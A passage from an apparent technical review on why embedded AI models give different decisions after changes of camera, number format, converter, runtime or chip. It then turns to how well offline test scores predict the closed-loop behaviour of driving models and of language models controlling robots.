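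Later work on cameras suggests a similar conclusion, but with looser controls. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) ran existing deepfake detectors on smartphone photographs and attributes their false alarms to the phones' image processing and the detectors' training data, not to scene brightness. The photographs came from the web, so the phones did not photograph the same scenes. Almost none of the dated photographs came from phones released since 2021. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) extends the argument to industrial cameras and to audio, where software may clip loud peaks or convert the sound to another format before the model receives it.

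### How engineers convert a model

A device often contains a converted version of the trained model. The trained model has a list of operations, such as "multiply by these weights" or "replace negative values with zero". A converter rewrites this list for the runtime, the program that will run the model on the device, and may merge or reorder some operations.

If the numbers stay in FP32, the model should compute almost the same function. Tiny differences remain because a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, so its errors are far smaller.

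Quantization changes the numbers themselves. Each group of numbers gets a scale, which is the step between neighbouring values that the 8-bit version can represent. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression across different makes of chip, gives the two formulas, here with shorter symbols:

q = clip(round(x / s))  and  x̂ = s × q

Here x is the original number, s is the scale, q is the stored integer and x̂ is the value that q stands for. Clipping keeps q within the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.347 is stored as 17, which stands for 0.34. Many schemes also add an offset, called the zero point, so that the range doesn't have to centre on zero.

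Engineers can set the scales for weights directly, but the values that pass between layers depend on the input. To set scales for these values, engineers run the model on a few hundred sample inputs, a step called calibration, and record how large the values get. If the largest is 5.08, the scale is 5.08 / 127 = 0.04, and a value of 1.23 is stored as 31, which represents 1.24. If one odd picture in the sample had produced a value of 10.16, the scale would be 0.08, and 1.23 would be stored as 15, which represents 1.20. With the narrower range, however, the device cuts any later value above 5.08 down to 5.08.

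On the device, the chip multiplies the integers (17 × 31 = 527), adds up many such products, and multiplies the sum by the two scales. For this one product, that gives 527 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.4216, while the original numbers would have given 0.4268. The chip then rounds the result to 8 bits again for the next layer.

*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) explains where two correct implementations of this calculation can differ. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order if the total fits into 32 bits, so differences must arise afterwards, when the chip applies the scales and rounds. A result of exactly 8.5 steps becomes 8 if the chip rounds ties to the nearest even number, and 9 if it rounds them away from zero. Later layers can carry that difference into the final scores.

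### Four converters

Developers commonly accept a converted model if its average performance matches the original's. *MobileAgeNet* (2026) reports that a small model for estimating people's ages from photographs had a mean error of 4.8387 years both before and after a change of file format. A match to four decimals makes large changes unlikely, but it would not reveal errors that grew for some faces and shrank equally for others. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Dutta and colleagues showed that equal accuracy can hide many such changes.

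Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested whether conversion changes a model's decisions on individual inputs. The experiment used five public models, four that classify images and one that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and four widely used converters: ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. Rane compared each converted version's decisions with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. All versions received the same numbers as input, so the camera, image processing and file format could not cause any differences. Before the main runs, Rane registered three claims and the thresholds for judging them.

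No decisions flipped in any of the 34 strict FP32 conversions. For a single image model, zero flips in 7,854 images puts the true flip rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. Developers need to check that a model labelled "FP32" actually runs in strict FP32, because TensorRT's default settings allow a faster, less precise mode, which flipped nine of one model's decisions.

INT8 conversion lowered the accuracy of two mobile networks, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, by 2.6 to 84 percentage points, depending on the converter. Any accuracy test would catch these losses, and most of the converted models would be too inaccurate to ship. Four conversions of the other two image models, ResNet 50 and DeiT, kept their accuracy to within one point but flipped between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions. The first registered claim was that at least half of the conversions that kept their accuracy would flip more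 than 1% of decisions, and all four did.

In a typical case, the original ResNet 50 assigned a photograph probabilities of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After LiteRT converted the model, it assigned 0.12 for golden retriever and 0.16 for cocker spaniel.

### Counting flips and counting instability

ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet 50 had the highest flip rate of the four, 4.07%, or about 320 of the 7,854 images. Its accuracy changed by only −0.15 points. Rane reports that this version corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. *HiFA4* (2026), on low-precision language models, gives the formula that links such counts to accuracy:

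change in accuracy = (errors fixed − errors introduced) / number of inputs = (102 − 114) / 7,854 = −0.0015

The fixed and introduced errors account for 216 flips. The other 104 or so must be images that the original and converted models both got wrong, but in different ways.

| Original → converted | Images | Effect on number correct | Counts as a flip | Counts towards instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
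| Wrong → right | 102 | +102 | yes | yes |
| Right → wrong | 114 | −114 | yes | yes |
| Wrong → a different wrong answer | about 104 | 0 | yes | no |
| Total | about 320 | −12 | 4.07% | 2.75% |

The 4.07% is not directly comparable with the 14–17% that Cidon and colleagues measured, so the two figures don't show that cameras matter about four times as much as quantization. The 4.07% counts all changes between two versions of a model on identical inputs, while the 14–17% counts only changes between right and wrong, across five phones, on photographs that differ slightly from the start. Treating the original and converted models as two phones, and counting only changes between right and wrong, would give an instability of 216 / 7,854, or 2.75%.

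Whether to count changes from one wrong answer to another depends on the product. A pet flap that opens for cats, for example, keeps a fox out if its model mistakes the fox for a dog, but lets it in if the model mistakes it for a cat. A change between these two mistakes affects the flip rate but not accuracy or instability.

### Which decisions flip

The golden retriever was a likely candidate for a flip because its lead was small. The gap between a model's two highest probabilities is called the margin. Rane's second registered claim was that small margins would predict the flips in every main INT8 conversion of the image models, and that different converters would flip the same images at least three times as often as chance.

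The claim failed as registered, although it held for ResNet 50 and DeiT. For those two models, a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one at least 90% of the time. On the two mobile networks, that figure fell as low as 63%. A conversion that damages a model badly also changes decisions that the model made with confidence. TensorRT flipped 98% of EfficientNet's decisions, which left hardly any unflipped images for comparison. A small margin is therefore a good guide to where a working conversion will differ from the original, but it is of little use for a broken one.

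Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove a condition that explains why the margin matters. Let p be a model's probabilities before a change and p′ its probabilities afterwards, and define the total movement as

TV = ½ Σ |p′ − p|

with the sum running over all classes. No single probability can rise or fall by more than TV. The leader can lose at most TV and a rival can gain at most TV, so the decision cannot flip if the margin is larger than 2 × TV. The golden retriever's margin was about 0.02, so a total movement of 0.01 could have been enough.

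This protects only the top label. A score just above a camera's alert threshold can still fall below it, even if every other class scores far lower.

The sample used for calibration matters nearly as much as the decision to quantize. Rane built the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet 50 twice, calibrating each build on a separate set of 256 images, and the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. For DeiT under LiteRT, the two builds disagreed on 4.16%, slightly more than the 3.65% on which the first build and the original model disagreed. A manufacturer could therefore repeat a conversion with new sample images and ship a device that classifies one image in 29 differently, with no change to the trained weights. A monitor might mistake such an update for tampering. Two samples are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

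### A test set of borderline cases

The results supported the remedy in Rane's third claim. Before converting anything, Rane ran the original model on 2,000 spare training inputs and kept the 200 with the smallest margins as a probe set. LiteRT's ResNet 50 flipped 51 of these probes, compared with 10 of 200 randomly chosen inputs. At least one probe flipped in each of the 40 image versions that had flipped 0.5% or more of the full test set, and in all six such text versions. No probe flipped in the 35 FP32 versions that had matched the original throughout.

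This would be too strict as a pass-or-fail test for most manufacturers, since it would reject all four INT8 conversions that kept their accuracy. The number of flipped probes is more useful, because ranking the image versions by it gave almost the same order as the full test set, with a rank correlation of 0.988. A manufacturer could use this number to choose between two conversions, or to decide which inputs a person should look at before release.

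The experiment's main gap is that it did not test any phones. ExecuTorch and LiteRT ran on desktop-type (x86) processors, and Rane notes that the ARM versions of their routines, which phones use, may round differently. Apple's Core ML could not run on the test machine. Rane also used each converter's documented settings, and a specialist who tuned them would probably get fewer flips.

### One INT8 file on several chips

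*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), which Rane cites as the closest earlier work, reports the complementary experiment. Shin ran one INT8 file of ResNet 50, with fixed scales, on hardware that included a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small single-board computer), an NVIDIA Jetson board for robots and vehicles, and an Intel desktop processor. In FP32, every pair of devices agreed on all 1,000 test images. In INT8, one pair agreed on all 1,000 and the other four pairs agreed on 958 to 965.

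Shin attributes the difference to the kernel, the routine that carries out the integer arithmetic on a particular chip. The pair in complete agreement shared a kernel, and the other pairs did not. The rate of disagreement did not depend on how different the chips were, as a processor and a graphics chip on the same Jetson board disagreed about as often as two unrelated processors. If a car runs the same model on two kinds of chip as a safety check and treats disagreement as a fault, about four images in every hundred would raise a false alarm at Shin's rates.

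The file did not work properly on two specialised AI chips. A compiler for DEEPX chips rejected it. Qualcomm's tools accepted it but ignored its scales without reporting an error, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own quantization restored accuracy to 73.5%. An error message is much better than a silent failure, because a manufacturer that checked only whether the model ran would have shipped the inaccurate Qualcomm version.

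Shin also tried making every weight scale a power of two, so that scaling introduces no rounding error. This had worked for Chen on a single graphics chip, but it reduced agreement between the Intel processor and the Raspberry Pi from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scales.

### Text classifiers in different conditions

Kasa and colleagues asked the same question about text. They trained 180 classifiers and varied the conditions in which each one ran, including the chip, the number format, and the other texts the computer processed at the same time.

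The largest effect came from padding, the blank entries that software adds to make texts equally long. In classifiers based on GPT-2, the padding went on the left, which shifted the position number of every real word. Changing the amount of padding changed the label in about a fifth of comparisons. Numbering only the real words, in training and in use, removed the effect. In classifiers with padding on the right, the amount of padding never changed the label.

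One form of INT8 recalculates its scale for each batch of inputs, so one unusual text can change the results for other texts in the batch. In batches of 256, swapping the other texts changed up to 3.65% of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier. Kasa and colleagues repeated the test on a Galaxy S25 and a Pixel 8a with batches of eight. All 64 sets of probabilities changed slightly, but no label did. With a fixed scale, the outputs on the phones' main processors were identical to the last bit.

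Moving classifiers from a graphics chip in FP32 to an ordinary processor in INT8 changed about 0.3% of labels for one type of classifier and 5.6% for another. In smaller tests that separated the two changes, switching only the chip altered none of 256 labels, while quantization altered a few.

### Does the processor matter?

Cidon and colleagues, Rane, and Kasa and colleagues all found that a full-precision (FP32) model makes the same decisions on different processors. Shin's FP32 results agree, so the dispute is about quantized models.

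Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Shin. They ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three generations of ARM processor, and the INT8 outputs were identical to the last bit. Two larger classifiers also gave identical outputs on a Pi 4 and a Pi 5, although the timings suggest that the two boards used different instructions. Quantization changed 8.0% and 6.8% of the larger classifiers' labels, and the same labels changed on both boards.

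The two papers' results conflict most directly for INT8 models run under ONNX Runtime on the Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76 processors. Shin found 35 disagreements in 1,000 images, while Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found none. Shin used a much larger model and an older version of ONNX Runtime on the A53. Shin argues that the version cannot be the cause because FP32 results matched across versions, but a new version could change the INT8 routines without changing the FP32 ones.

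Chen's analysis suggests that both could be right, because two kernels can add the products in different ways and still agree if they scale and round the total identically. The kernels on the Pi 4 and Pi 5 seem to do so, and some of those in Shin's test evidently did not. On this reading, a shared kernel guarantees agreement, but different kernels can also agree. Shin's rule is based on only one pair with a shared kernel, and on one unit of each device.

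Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point to an instruction used on older Intel-type processors that adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, which the chip would record as 32,767. The cap makes integer addition inexact, so the result can depend on how the products are grouped. This might explain some of the disagreements involving Shin's Intel chip, which lacks the newer instruction that avoids the cap. It cannot explain disagreements between the A53 and A76, which are both ARM processors.

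The software often seems to affect a model's output more than the chip does. *MLVC* tested a single INT8 layer and found that ONNX Runtime, with FP32 scales, gave matching outputs on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm processors. Different runtimes on the same processor gave slightly different outputs. Graphics chips and dedicated AI chips were less consistent, and several of them rounded or multiplied in non-standard ways.

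Three other works compare decisions across chips. *Heirloom* (2026) ran personalised language models on phones and on a graphics chip. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on multiple-choice questions about drone missions, running them on a Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board. Both devices used the same 4-bit files but different runtime software, so any difference in answers could come from the chip or the software. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) tested a spiking network, a type of model whose units fire when they pass a threshold, on two NVIDIA graphics chips.

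| Work | Model | Hardware compared | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cidon and colleagues | Image classifier, PNG files | Five phones | None |
| Kasa and colleagues | Text classifiers, not quantized | Graphics chip and processor | 0 of 256 |
| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | Two image classifiers, INT8 | Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 | 0 of 500 for each |
| *Heirloom* | Personalised language models | Phones and graphics chip | 26 of 2,260 (1.2%) |
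| Shin | Image classifier, INT8, different kernels | Four pairs of chips | 35–42 of 1,000 |
| Michelson and colleagues | Two language models, 4-bit | Mac and robotics board | 56 and 224 of 1,999 (2.8% and 11.2%) |
| *Learning Without Clocks* | Spiking network | Two graphics chips | 11 of 99 |

The spiking network is an exception to the agreement about full-precision models. The paper's likely explanation is that the network's internal thresholds magnify tiny rounding differences, much as a camera's alert threshold would. On the drone questions, similar accuracy scores again hid many changed answers. The model with 224 changed answers scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board. On the board, it lost 79 correct answers, gained 59, and gave a different wrong answer to the other 86 questions. Michelson and colleagues repeated 20 of the changed questions for each model three times on each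 machine, and the same disagreements came back every time.

### From a changed decision to a changed device

The first claim about embedded models is well supported for individual decisions. The same trained weights can give different answers after a change of camera, image format, number format or runtime, and in some quantized models after a change of chip. The effect ranges from no changed decisions to more than a tenth of them, so a manufacturer would have to measure it for each product.

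A changed answer from the model may not change what the device does. A camera that reports "dog" for any breed would behave the same whether its model chose golden retriever or cocker spaniel. Frigate's median may discard a single changed answer. No drone flew in the experiment by Michelson and colleagues, so nobody knows how many of the 224 changed answers would have altered a flight or whether the next decision would have corrected them.

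A small numerical difference can also have a much larger effect than one would expect from any flip rate. *MLVC* describes a test of an earlier AI video format in which the receiver has to reproduce part of the sender's calculation exactly. When a 96-frame video was compressed on the AI section of an Apple M3 Pro chip and played back on the graphics section of the same type of chip, none of the frames decoded correctly.

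## Tests of whole devices in simulation and in the laboratory

Developers usually test an embedded model on stored examples and summarise the result as a score, such as the share of pictures it labels correctly. Experiments with cars and robots have tested how well such a score predicts the behaviour of the complete device, and how much that behaviour changes when only the model changes.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

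A lane-keeping car might use a camera and a model that turns each picture into a steering angle. In an open-loop test, engineers give the model pictures recorded while a person drove and compare each predicted angle with the angle the driver chose. The next picture comes from the recording, whatever the model predicted. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a real or simulated car, so each prediction affects where the car goes and what the camera sees next.

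Suppose a small steering error leaves a car pointing half a degree to the left at 20 metres per second. In the open-loop test, this counts as one small error, and the next picture shows the car back in the middle of the lane. In the closed-loop test, the car is about 17 centimetres off centre after one second and, if nothing corrects it, 87 centimetres off after five seconds, enough for a car of ordinary width to touch the line of a 3.5-metre lane.

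A closed loop can shrink an error or enlarge it, depending on how the model responds to the pictures in between, which show the road from slightly too far left. If the training data included drivers steering back from there, the model will probably correct the error within a second or two. If the drivers always stayed in the middle, the training data contained no such pictures, and the next prediction may be worse than the first.

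### How errors compound

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved how large the damage can become in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here J is the expected total penalty over a trip of T steps, π* is the expert and π is the model. The penalty for each step is between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 if it is inside. The error rate ε is the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters.

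With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a model whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make εT = 0.1 mistakes per trip on average, adding at most 0.1 to the cost. The bound is εT² = 10, a hundred times larger.

An extreme case reaches the bound. Suppose the only difficult step is the first, when the car pulls out of a parking space. The model gets that step wrong 10% of the time and would make no other mistake on the expert's route, so its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001. If a wrong start leaves the car lost for all 100 steps, the expected number of lost steps per trip is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

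*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a calculation in which the chance of a mistake, ε, is the same at every step. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the car is lost from that step onwards, for T − t + 1 steps. Over a 100-step run, the expected number of lost steps is about 4.9. This is about half the bound, but still 49 times the figure for mistakes that don't affect later steps.

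The total can't exceed T, because each of the T steps adds at most 1. With ε = 0.001, the bound is greater than T once T exceeds 1,000, which a car making 20 decisions a second reaches in 50 seconds. The bound is uninformative on longer trips, so it can't be used to predict how often a real car will crash.

The bound also allows for the worst possible behaviour after a mistake. Many devices recover, and for them Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound on the extra cost, uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε must now be measured in the situations that the model itself reaches. If a wrong action adds at most three steps outside the lane, the bound for the same numbers is 3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3.

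Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to keep a model's error rate low in the situations its own actions lead to. The model acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the developers add these examples to the training data and train the model again. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, asking an expert for more answers cannot beat simply copying the expert. DAgger is most useful when the model can recover from mistakes, as a car usually can after drifting a few centimetres.

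### Driving models that score well and drive badly

We cannot tell from theory alone how often a model with low error drives badly in practice. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, while an automated expert controlled the accelerator and brake. The models differed in their training data, network and training method. The researchers tested each model on 25 trips in a town and weather that were not in the training data, and compared the share of trips it completed with its mean squared steering error on recordings.

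The absolute correlation was only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). It was calculated from only the half of the results with the lowest open-loop error, and leaving out the worst half tends to lower a correlation. But a manufacturer choosing a model for release also compares mostly good candidates.

Tests on more varied recordings were better at predicting how well a model would drive. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they came from three cameras instead of one. Two of those cameras faced 30 degrees left and right, so their pictures resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. This fits the theory, since these recordings test the model on situations that its mistakes might produce.

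Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar open-loop error. One completed most trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Theகrashing model's predictions included a large error in the middle of a turn, but this barely changed an average taken over hours of mostly straight road.

These experiments are also good evidence that the model changes what the whole device does, because the simulated car stayed the same. In the new town, the share of completed trips ranged from 0% to 56%, depending on how the researchers had built and trained the model. The surroundings also mattered, as one model completed 76% of its trips in the town where it had trained but 4% in the new one.

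Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a similar mismatch among planners, the programs that choose a car's path. They used nuPlan, which combines a simulator with 1,300 hours of recorded real driving. Learned planners forecast the human driver's path well, but in closed-loop tests a set of rules more than twenty years old beat all of them. A hybrid of rules and a learned planner beat 24 competitors in the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

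The simulator may have somewhat favoured rule-based planning. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own results, also reports the highest closed-loop scores for a rule-based planner, IDM, and notes that the simulated traffic follows a similar rule. A planner built on the assumption that other cars behave as it does will do well if they do. Its lead might be smaller on a real road, where some drivers brake late or cut in.

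In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a more modern driving model, on harder routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. They used a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other offences. A car that completes 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 0.4.

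| Open-loop measure | Correlation with completed trips, Codevilla and colleagues | Correlation with driving score, Aich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Share of errors above a set fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Errors weighted by the model's uncertainty | – | 0.69 |

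The two columns use different measures of good driving, so part of the fall from 0.65 to 0.22 may come from the driving score. Aich and colleagues attribute the earlier success to simple test conditions that ignored collisions.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the model several times on the same picture, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and calculate how much the predictions vary. A two-degree error at a junction where the predictions vary widely counts for more than the same error on a straight road where they agree. When they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained models instead, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.80. The measure includes weights that the researchers optimised, which can inflate a correlation, so a test on new models would be useful.

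An open-loop score is therefore some guide to how well a car drives, but a poor basis for choosing between two good models. Aich and colleagues cite a result by Li and colleagues in which a simple model without vision was competitive on a leaderboard that used open-loop scores. The model had no means of detecting pedestrians, so it could hardly stop for them.

### Changing only the model in a robot

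Engineers can connect different general-purpose language models to the same robot, which makes it easier to separate the model's influence from the body's. In *Butter-Bench*, an early test of this kind, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) of Andon Labs evaluated language models as a robot's planner, leaving out the vision-language-action (VLA) model that many robots use to turn pictures and instructions into movements. The best language models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world did no better.

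Language models have since become much better at controlling robots. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), they ranked first and second in Playground's index of robot-control systems in November 2026, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

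Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in which every model controls the same simulated body. The robot, a Unitree G1, has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practises in five scenes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

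The robot succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with GPT-6.2 Astra, 43 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 with GPT-6.2 Sol. The results for Fable and Sol are too close to rank the two models on 100 episodes. Astra's 18-episode lead over Fable is harder to attribute to chance. However, each model's notes also differed, so the comparison covers the model together with the code it wrote for itself.

The 61 successes with GPT-6.2 Astra were unevenly spread across the tasks. The robot succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. With every model, the robot reached the goal in every navigation episode and failed to get any laundry into the washing machine. Across all the models, it got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

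量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a similar comparison on real hardware. The robotics company XDOF tested models on six workstations with two-armed robots, and each model attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times. The average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With the newer model, the robot also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Chance is unlikely to explain a doubling over hundreds of trials per model. If XDOF kept the control software the same, the new model caused nearly all of the improvement.

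Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has moved from the laboratory into car production. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%. The rate rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

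The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed and put them into sorted containers. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) gives a success rate of 96%, but adds that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. Without the number of trials, readers cannot work out how precise the 96% figure is.

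The robot's reliability also depends on whether the 96% applies to single brackets or to full containers. If it applies to single brackets, and mistakes are independent, the robot would get a container of ten right only about two-thirds of the time, since 0.96^10 ≈ 0.66. It is much more reliable if the figure applies to full containers. Either way, the result is for two models working together, one tracking the sequence of steps and the other moving the arms and hands.

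### Changing the body or the connection

Fewer tests run the same model in different bodies. Google DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, ran on a humanoid with five-fingered hands and on a pair of arms with simple grippers. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 32% to 92% for the hands and 74% to 90% for the grippers. The tasks differed, so these rates don't show whether grippers are more reliable. A fair test would give both bodies the same task. With the same hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in only 36% of the time, so the choice of task alone can change the result by more than 50 points.

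How engineers connect a model to a robot also has a large effect on what the robot can do. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or use simple tools for orientation. A humanoid whose language model supervises a pretrained controller depends on at least two trained models, so a better language model may not help if the controller keeps letting the robot fall.

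Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports an apparently opposite result from a two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it instead chose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test. The two findings are compatible because arms fixed to a bench can't fall over, whereas a humanoid has to keep its balance, which a pretrained controller does better. Ready-made movements also help only if they suit the object in front of the robot.

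新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest, RoboColiseum, whose organisers connected four language models to robots through the same control program. The top two nearly tied, scoring 76.28% and 75.99%. All four did worse than a specialised robot model on tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

The organisers then removed parts of the control program. Without feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. On average, the number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier actions, the robot put a block into a box in two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating a movement that did not work.

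Four layouts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the repeated movement is informative because its cause is obvious. A model that receives no history cannot distinguish a first attempt from a fifth. The fault lay in what the surrounding program sent the model, although someone watching the robot might blame the model for being stubborn. The same weights can therefore produce different device behaviour depending on that program, as well as the different individual decisions seen in the conversion and camera experiments.

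### Software that absorbs errors

The rest of the device can also keep a model's error from having any visible effect. Codevilla and colleagues point out that steering errors in random directions may only make a car sway slightly around its path, while a steady error in one direction eventually causes a crash. The car's motion averages out the random errors. An open-loop score that adds up the size of the errors does not distinguish between the two kinds.

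Engineers can strengthen this effect by limiting how fast an output can change, which hides brief errors but hardly affects lasting ones. Suppose a model sets a vehicle's steering angle 20 times a second, and ordinary code lets the angle change by at most 0.2 degrees each time. If the model's output is five degrees too high in a single frame, the wheels turn by 0.2 degrees and return in the next frame, and the passengers feel nothing. If the output is one degree too high in every frame, the full error reaches the wheels after a quarter of a second.

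The limit also slows down correct responses. If a child runs into the road and the model correctly commands a five-degree turn, the limit stretches the turn over 1.25 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 25 metres in that time. Designers have to choose how much of the model's good behaviour to give up to suppress its errors.

A fallback rule replaces the model's action with a safer one. For example, a robot vacuum might stop whenever its bumper touches something, whatever its camera model reports. If the model overlooks a chair leg, the vacuum stops instead of pushing on. The model's error still changes the device's behaviour, but it causes a short delay rather than damage. Testers who counted only breakages would therefore miss the error, which they could find by counting the stops.

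The success of the hybrid planner in the nuPlan challenge suggests that combining rules with a learned model can help, but a ranking does not show how many of the model's errors the rules kept from affecting the vehicle's actions. An experimenter could measure this kind of effect directly by inserting wrong model outputs into a working device at a known rate and recording how often its actions change. If quantization flipped 4% of a camera's decisions but changed its uploads in only 0.5% of cases, the surrounding code would have prevented seven-eighths of the flips from affecting uploads. For a device whose actions affect its next input, the experimenter would have to keep watching after each inserted error, because the effect might not appear for several seconds.

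### What simulation leaves out

Much of the evidence on driving comes from simulators, where a model can crash on every trip without wrecking a real car. The CARLA simulator simplifies momentum and friction and does not yet include uneven surfaces such as brick roads and potholes. A simulated car may therefore stay on course and record steadier camera images where a real car would bounce.

To see whether their findings held outside the simulator, Aich and colleagues ran small camera-guided vehicles indoors among traffic lights and moving toys, and a converted radio-controlled car on an uneven outdoor route with pedestrians. Error weighted by uncertainty again predicted driving best indoors, but the plain error in the model's actions correlated better with the driving score outdoors. The simulator's ranking of open-loop measures therefore only partly held. The real vehicles also used smaller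 models and no laser scanner, so the difference can't all be due to the simulation. The researchers have not yet tested full-sized cars.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61% of episodes with the simulated humanoid and 41.2% of trials with XDOF's real arms. The bodies and tasks were different, so this difference of about 20 points does not measure the gap between simulation and reality. To measure that gap, researchers would have to build a simulated copy of one robot and its tasks, then run the same model on both the robot and the copy. The gap can be large. Raffin and colleagues' walking controllers, for example, performed much worse on a real robot than in simulation.

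Laboratory results may also fail to carry over to a factory. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, described only a small drop in performance when Apollo 2 moved from the laboratory to the real Mercedes-Benz line. Cardenas gave no figure in that account and has an interest in reporting a small drop. The robot also had several weeks of additional training, so a robot without that training may show a larger drop at a new factory.

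Tests can easily leave out delays as well, because a simulator, unlike a real room, can pause while a model computes. *Robot-Use Agents* identifies the delay between commands, caused by slow reasoning and the internet connection, as a remaining limit on robots controlled by language models. Toropov had to adjust the two-armed robot's set-up for this delay. A block on a table stays still during a one-second delay, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres. An open-loop test would give the car's model the same score with or without that delay.

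## Measurements from outside: power, timing, network traffic and activations

The experimenters who tested cars and robots could choose which model to run. People who buy a finished product usually can't, because the manufacturer locks the software. They can still record when the product acts, what it sends over the network, and how much time and power it uses. From these measurements they can establish what the product does, but showing which part of that behaviour comes from the model is harder.

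### How a speaker wakes

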